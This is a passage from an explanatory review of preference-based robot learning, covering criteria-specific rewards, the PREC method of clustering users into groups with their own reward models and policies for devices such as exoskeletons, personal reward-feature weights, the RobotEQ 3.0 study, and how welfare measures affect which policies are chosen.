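| Folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The lead of 38 percentage points over the next-best method, imitation, somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. In the cube task, only the new method could be given the choice of bowl, so the others had to guess among three. Without that task, the averages are 73% and 40%, still a large difference. The result for the shorts is less certain, since it amounts to 11 successes against 6 or 5.

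The method can also combine qualities that no recording showed together. In a simulated task, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right one. When the researchers asked for both speed and the right peg, the trained robot took 253 time steps, compared with about 390 for policies trained on overall preferences.

Judges named their own criteria only for the toast task. Across 295 pairs of videos, they used 41 different labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics. Asking only for an overall preference would have hidden this variety. The researchers fixed the criteria for the other three tasks in advance, so the average mainly shows the benefit of separating criteria, regardless of who chooses them.

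### Whether end users could do the same

Three of the researchers ran the robot experiments and collected the preferences, and the paper reports no judgments from end users. But users can name criteria. The people who helped design the feeding robot FEAST came up with 46 types of request. *PARAssist* (2026) describes earlier robots that learned from users directly, including one that adapted how it dressed a person to the movements she found comfortable, and one that sorted household objects by following a user's written examples.

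The amount of work is a bigger obstacle. The people with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study took about 44 seconds per comparison, so 295 pairs would take them more than three and a half hours. Torne and colleagues found that each judgment took a little over half as long when people gave several per pair. Even at that rate, five judgments per pair would take 2.7 times as long as one, or nearly ten hours for a single task. This is a rough estimate because the videos differ, but few people would spend that long giving feedback on a task like making toast.

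Annotators could do most of this work by teaching the reward model what each criterion looks like, so the user would only choose the scores she wants. This should work well for speed, which everyone recognises. "Careful" is harder because an annotator may use the word for a robot that doesn't chip the plates, while the user means one that slows down near her face. She could then ask for the highest level of care and get a robot that protects the plates but doesn't slow down near her face.

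A developer could check for this by having annotators and users judge the same pairs on the same named criteria. If both groups agree which handover is faster and which is gentler but disagree about which is better, they weigh speed and gentleness differently, and the user can settle that by choosing the scores. If they disagree about which handover is gentler, the reward model has to learn gentleness from users.

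Users would also be limited to the policy's fixed set of criteria, since adding a new one requires further training. The policy can't reliably produce a movement unlike any in its recordings, however clearly someone describes it. Choosing target scores also takes some skill, because the robot may not be able to achieve top scores on every criterion at once.

### What a general model leaves to the user

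A developer who wants a robot to suit a particular person can use a general reward model to check whether the robot completed the task, then ask that person to compare only the successful attempts. Suppose a robot arm hands over a cup in 12 ways, and the model correctly rejects four in which the cup falls or ends up in the wrong place. A knockout tournament among the remaining eight takes the user seven comparisons, instead of the 11 needed for all 12, and she doesn't have to teach the robot not to drop the cup. As with the safety limits for self-driving cars, checking completion first also prevents a preference for gentle movement from outweighing success at the task.

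But some tasks have no neutral definition of success. In Torne and colleagues' table-setting task, the most formal arrangement had the small plate to the left of the large one, and the least formal had it on the right. A family that always puts it on the right may see the formal version as a mistake. "Put the books back" may mean anywhere on the shelf to one person and alphabetical order to another. The user has to say what counts as finished before a general model can check tasks like these.

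If the model passes an attempt in which the arm knocked over a bowl, the user can reject it herself, provided the video shows the bowl. But if the model wrongly rejects an attempt, she never learns that the option existed. For example, a time limit suited to a laboratory test could remove a slow handover that she would have chosen. The developer should therefore also show her some of the rejected attempts.

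## One reward model for each group of users: the PREC proposal

A developer who learns from end users still has to deal with their disagreements. Pooling their answers into one reward can leave a minority with behaviour they dislike, as with the robot arm's handovers. Training a separate policy for each user would avoid this, but each person may give only a few dozen answers, and the developer would have to check that every policy is safe. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, short for preference-based reward clustering. It sorts users into a few groups with similar preferences, then trains one reward model and one policy for each group.

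### What the exoskeleton rules require

Kim and colleagues use powered exoskeletons to explain why the number of policies matters. In the United States, an exoskeleton for people with paralysed or weakened legs is a Class II medical device, available only on prescription. The manufacturer must validate its software, analyse its risks and test it on patients. Kim and colleagues argue that repeating this for each wearer's policy would be a substantial burden.

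*Classification of the Powered Lower Extremity Exoskeleton* (2015), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order that contains the rule, requires this work but is less specific. It requires only "appropriate" software validation and does not mention personalised policies or how many a device may have. It allows for some adjustment, because the instructions must explain how to fit the patient, what "all available programs" do and how to program the device. The FDA's product database still lists powered exoskeletons under this regulation.

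The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans for updating devices that use AI. A manufacturer with such a plan can make the changes in it without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). It is unclear whether a plan could cover training a new policy for every wearer.

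The case for a few policies therefore rests more on cost and technical risk than on a legal limit, but it is still a good one. If a wearer can adjust only the length of her step, engineers can test the shortest step, the longest and several in between. But a neural network trained on her answers might do something unexpected on a slope that nobody tested, and she could fall. If testing a policy took 20 hours, testing one for each of 1,000 wearers would take 20,000 hours, while testing five group policies would take 100.

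### From good-or-bad labels to groups

In PREC, each user labels short stretches of robot behaviour, one at a time, as good or bad. Users don't have to label the same stretches.

Before using any labels, PREC trains an *encoder*, *f*, a neural network that turns the robot's situation *s* and action *a* into a list of 128 numbers. The encoder learns from everyone's recordings by predicting how the robot's situation will change after each action. The recordings contain far more movement than any one user has labelled, and a mistaken label can't affect this stage. PREC then freezes the encoder.

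Each group *k* gets a small network, *h*<sub>k</sub>, that turns the encoder's numbers into a reward. The average reward over the *T* steps of a segment τ determines the chance that a member of the group calls it good:

$$R_k(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_k\big(f(s_t, a_t)\big), \qquad P(\text{good} \mid \tau, k) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(R_k(\tau)\big)$$

A segment with a score of 0 has a 50% chance of being called good.

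The developer chooses the number of groups, *K*, but nobody tells PREC who belongs together. It alternates between assigning users to groups and updating the groups' reward models. To assign user *i*, it calculates *L*<sub>ik</sub>, the probability that group *k*'s model gives to all her labels together. The probability that she belongs to the group is then

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_j \rho_j L_{ij}}$$

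where ρ<sub>k</sub> is the share of users expected in group *k*. PREC puts her in the group with the highest probability.

Suppose the robot arm that hands over cups has two groups of users, equal in size. At this stage of training, the "brisk" model gives a fast handover an 80% chance of being called good and a slow one 30%. The "gentle" model gives 30% for fast and 80% for slow. Three users have each labelled three handovers.

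| User | Labels | Probability under brisk model | Probability under gentle model | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fast good, fast good, slow bad | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018 | brisk (96%) |
| B | slow good, slow good, fast bad | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448 | gentle (96%) |
| C | fast good, slow good, fast bad | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.048 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168 | gentle (78%) |

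User C contradicted herself about fast handovers, so her assignment is less certain. PREC still treats her as a full member of the gentle group until the next round, when it may reassign her based on the updated models.

### How small groups borrow labels

If PREC updated each reward model only on its own members' labels, a group with one or two members could learn their mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore let some influence leak between groups. A user's labels count fully in her own group and have a small weight ν in every other group. Writing ω<sub>ik</sub> for the weight of user *i* in group *k*, and *y*<sub>im</sub> for her label of segment τ<sub>im</sub>, the update is

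$$\min_{h_k} \sum_i \omega_{ik} \sum_m -\log P(y_{im} \mid \tau_{im}, k), \qquad \omega_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if user } i \text{ is in group } k \\ \nu & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Kim and colleagues set ν to 0.05 and run eight rounds of assignment and updating. They prove that neither step can worsen an overall measure of fit, as long as the expected group sizes stay fixed. The measure therefore converges, though a different starting point could lead to different groups.

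The leak makes reward models less accurate for small minorities. Suppose one of 30 users is alone in her group and everyone gives the same number of labels. In her reward model, she has a weight of 1 and the other 29 users have a combined weight of 1.45. If she calls fast handovers good 80% of the time and the others do so 30% of the time, her model learns a rate of about 50%. If she were in a group of ten users who shared her tastes, the rate would be 75%.

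With this leak, outsiders outweigh members in any group that contains fewer than one in 21 users, regardless of the total number of users. If a company had 10,000 users, the model for a group of 400 would depend more on the other 9,600, even though 400 people supply plenty of labels. A developer should therefore reduce the leak as the number of users grows.

Once the groups are final, PREC scores all the recordings with each group's reward model and trains one policy per group on the scored recordings. Because training uses only recordings, nobody has to walk in an exoskeleton while it tries out new movements, though someone still has to test the finished policies.

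### Experiments with thirty scripted users

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with one, two or four legs. The 30 users were computer scripts. Each script scored a segment on three qualities, such as stable posture, regular gait and energy efficiency, and gave each quality its own weight. It labeled the segment good if the weighted score was above 0.5.

One experiment checked whether PREC grouped similar users together after 50 labels per user. The table gives the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when users are much more like their own group than the nearest other group, and close to 0 when they are about equally like both.

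| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| A model for each user, then grouping | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Each user's weights on the true qualities, then grouping | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC's lead is small with two groups and large with five. Unlike PREC, the method in the third row had access to the three qualities behind the users' labels. But it had to estimate each user's weights from 50 labels before grouping anyone, while PREC could use similar users' labels throughout.

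In a second experiment, the researchers trained policies and measured how well each suited its users. Each script gave 50 labels for each of two robots and 100 for each of the others. A user's *utility* was the average score her script gave to the movements of her group's policy. The researchers summarised the 30 utilities in three ways. *Utilitarian welfare* is their average, and *egalitarian welfare* is the average among the worst-off 30%. *Nash welfare* is their geometric mean, the *N*th root of the product of the *N* utilities, so it falls sharply if anyone's utility is close to zero.

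With accurate labels, PREC with three or five groups generally had the highest welfare on all three measures. The alternatives included one policy for everyone, a separate policy for each user, and three earlier methods for handling diverse preferences. The pattern mostly held when the researchers corrupted the labels, for example by flipping some at random. This altered 16% of the labels in one test and 28% in another. The table shows PREC's results averaged over versions with two, three and five groups.

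| Simulated robot | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.798 | 0.574 | 0.785 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.427 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.766 | 0.585 | 0.753 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.577 | 0.481 | 0.572 |

A script labels a segment good only if it scores above 0.5. Ant's policies did better than the alternatives, but they fell short of that threshold for the average user and far short of it for the worst-off.

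Kim and colleagues also removed parts of PREC to see what each contributed. The full version did best on every measure for every robot. On Walker2d, removing the leak lowered egalitarian welfare from 0.481 to 0.364. On Hopper, however, using the leak without the shared encoder lowered average welfare from 0.680 to 0.643. One of the figures for Ant must be wrong, because Nash welfare (0.421) is higher than average welfare (0.413), and Nash welfare is a geometric mean, which can't exceed the ordinary average.

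PREC's advantage also depends on how many labels each user gives. On Hopper, PREC clearly beat both the shared policy and individual policies with 10 to 50 labels per user. With 500 labels, individual policies had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. If an exoskeleton wearer had to walk for 15 seconds before giving each label, 50 labels would take about 13 minutes and 500 would take just over two hours. When labels were scarce, the shared policy did surprisingly well for the worst-off users, with the highest or nearly the highest egalitarian welfare.

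The users were scripts, so the experiments show that PREC can recover groups from sparse and noisy labels, but not that real users form such groups. Kim and colleagues leave tests with people and physical robots to future work. The scripts were equally strict, since they all used 0.5 as the threshold for calling a segment good. Real people with the same tastes may differ in how easily they are pleased. PREC could put generous and strict raters in separate groups, then train two nearly identical policies and leave fewer groups for people who want something different.

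### Shared features with personal weights

PREC gives everyone in a group the same reward. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead let each person have her own. They assume that people care about the same qualities, called reward features, but give them different weights:

$$r_h(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{hj}\,\phi_j(x, y)$$

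Here φ<sub>j</sub> measures feature *j* of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *w*<sub>hj</sub> is how much person *h* values that feature. A neural network learns both the features and the weights from many people's preference pairs, each labeled with the person who made the choice, so nobody has to name the features. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only her weights by logistic regression, a standard method that needs little data. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum for robots and learns each person's weights from her rankings of the robot's movements.

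Suppose a handover has two features, speed and gentleness. The fast handover scores 1.0 for speed and 0.2 for gentleness, and the slow one scores 0.3 and 0.9. Someone who gives speed a weight of 1 and gentleness a weight of 2 has a reward of 1.4 for the fast handover and 2.1 for the slow one, so she would choose the fast one 33% of the time. Someone who weights the two features equally would choose each handover half the time, but PREC with two groups would have to assign that person to either the brisk group or the gentle group.

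Barreto and colleagues also analysed how to spend a fixed budget for labels. With *m* people giving *n* answers each, their limit on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where *V*<sub>within</sub> is how much the model's errors vary from one answer to the next by the same person, and *V*<sub>between</sub> is how much its average error varies between people. More answers per person reduce only the first part. If both quantities are equal, 1,500 people giving one answer each produce a limit five times lower than 30 people giving 50 each. A company with many users could therefore learn the shared features by asking each of them very little, though it would need several answers from anyone whose weights it wanted to fit.

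One test of the method used chatbot answers and artificial users, who each liked or disliked 13 features, such as length or the number of adverbs. After seeing ten choices from a new user, the model correctly predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both now old models, did no better than chance with the same ten choices. The method performed well with 30 choices and only slightly better with more. In another test, existing reward models stood in for people, and the method matched or beat a single shared reward model in most cases.

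Kim and colleagues didn't compare PREC with a reward-feature model, which assumes that users differ only in how they weight the same qualities. Their scripted users fit that assumption exactly, since only their weights on three qualities differed. The comparison would show how much people lose by sharing a group's reward instead of having their own.

Personal weights don't solve the problem of validation. Barreto and colleagues point to methods that can immediately produce a policy for any set of weights, but each set may make an exoskeleton walk differently. A developer could combine the two approaches by training and testing five policies, then using a new user's weights to predict which she would like best. A few dozen answers from her would be enough to suggest one of the tested policies.

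### Whether people differ in lasting ways

Learning separate rewards helps only if the disagreement is between people. Suppose 70% of all answers favour the slow handover. If 70% of users always prefer slow and the rest always prefer fast, a robot that knows its user can satisfy everyone. If every user picks slow 70% of the time, the robot can do no better than 70%, even if it knows who she is. Barreto and colleagues express the general result as

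$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\max(z_h,\, 1 - z_h)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}_h[z_h],\, 1 - \mathbb{E}_h[z_h]\big)$$

where *z*<sub>h</sub> is the chance that person *h* prefers slow. The left side is the best a robot can do when it knows its user, and the right side is the best it can do otherwise. They are 100% and 70% in the first case, and both 70% in the second.

For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) showed ten people pictures of 1,800 situations, such as a wheelchair user in a crowded tourist attraction, and asked them to pick one or more of five actions a robot should take. The participants also answered 78 questions about themselves, including their personality, trust in robots and empathy. The researchers had chosen these ten from 20 volunteers because their answers to these questions differed most.

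The researchers then asked 18 AI models to predict each person's choices, with and without this profile. The best version of the profile raised every model's overall score, by 2 to 17 points out of 100. But the researchers picked the best of ten versions for each person and model after seeing the results, which would produce some improvement even if the profiles were useless. The profile's content seemed to matter little. For one participant, a model's score rose from 59 to between 76 and 78, whether the profile described her trust in robots, her neuroticism or everything about her.

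Another possible explanation is that profiles helped partly by making models name more actions. Half of the score measures how closely the predicted actions match the person's choices, and the other half is the share of situations in which at least one prediction is right. Participants picked 2.24 of the five actions on average, so a model that always named all five would score about 77 to 81, while the best model with a profile scored 75. In the paper's example, the model named one action without the profile and three with it. Giving the models another participant's profile would show whether the details about the person matter.

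Each participant also judged 20 of the situations twice. The researchers gave more weight to the answers of more consistent participants but don't report how consistent anyone was. *RobotEQ 3.0* therefore shows that people chose differently, but not how much of the difference would last.

Similar people didn't reliably make similar choices either. Pairs with similar trust in robots tended to agree more, while pairs with similar extraversion tended to agree less. With only ten people, these patterns could be due to chance, and they give a developer no good reason to group users by a personality questionnaire. Grouping people by their judgments of the robot, as PREC does, is safer. To check whether the groups last, a developer could ask users to label new clips a month later and see how many stay in the same group.

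### Who chooses the number of groups

Kim and colleagues let the company that deploys the robot choose the number of groups, and it can choose fewer where regulation is strict. The company has a reason to keep the number low, because it has to pay for testing each policy. Testing a policy for 20 people costs as much as testing one for 2,000, so small groups are the most likely to be merged into larger ones. The users who would lose their policy have a claim to take part in the decision.

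The choice of welfare measure can also decide the result. Suppose a company with ten users can deploy either of two sets of policies. The first gives nine users a utility of 0.9 and the tenth 0.1. The second gives everyone 0.7.

| | Nine at 0.9, one at 0.1 | Everyone at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (average) | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Nash (geometric mean) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Egalitarian (worst-off 30%) | 0.63 | 0.70 |
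| Worst-off user | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The first set does better on the first two measures and worse on the others. If the second set gave everyone 0.6, the first would do better on all three of Kim and colleagues' measures, even though it leaves one user with almost nothing. Their egalitarian measure averages over nearly a third of the users, so it can hide one person's bad result.

PREC is trained to fit people's labels, not to maximise any of these measures, and the researchers calculate welfare afterwards. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, makes the choice of measure explicit. It studies a family of measures that runs from the average utility to the utility of the worst-off person, with Nash welfare in between, and warns that the best policy can change sharply from one measure to another. Its algorithms find a small set of policies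 that contains a nearly optimal one for every measure in the family. People can then compare actual policies before they commit to an abstract idea of fairness, though someone still has to choose.

The scripts all used the same scale from 0 to 1, but with real users the company would also have to decide how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. If a user rates everything low, an egalitarian measure may treat her as badly served when she is only hard to please. Nash welfare avoids part of this problem, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same number doesn't change which policy ranks highest.

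### People who fit no group

PREC assigns everyone to a group, even people who fit none of them. Suppose a user would rather the robot put the cup on the table than hand it to her. She labels two fast handovers and one slow one as bad. The brisk model gives these labels a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.028, and the gentle model gives them 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.098. PREC therefore puts her in the gentle group with a probability of 78%, the same as for user C, although she rejected every handover. The percentage only compares how well the two groups fit her, so it can be high even when both fit badly.

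A developer can look for users whom none of the groups fits by checking how well the chosen model predicts each user's labels, especially labels not used in training. A poor result may mean that a user answers carelessly or that she wants something the groups don't offer. If she gives the same labels a second time, the developer should ask her what is wrong. The developer can't learn from good-or-bad labels for handovers, for example, that she wants the cup on the table.

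Having only a few policies also allows a simpler safeguard. Once the developer has tested five policies, a user can try them all and choose one herself, treating PREC's assignment as a suggestion. An exoskeleton wearer could do this in a single clinic visit, with a clinician present in case a gait unsettles her. If she rejects all five, the clinic could adjust one by hand within tested limits, and the developer would have a reason to train a sixth.
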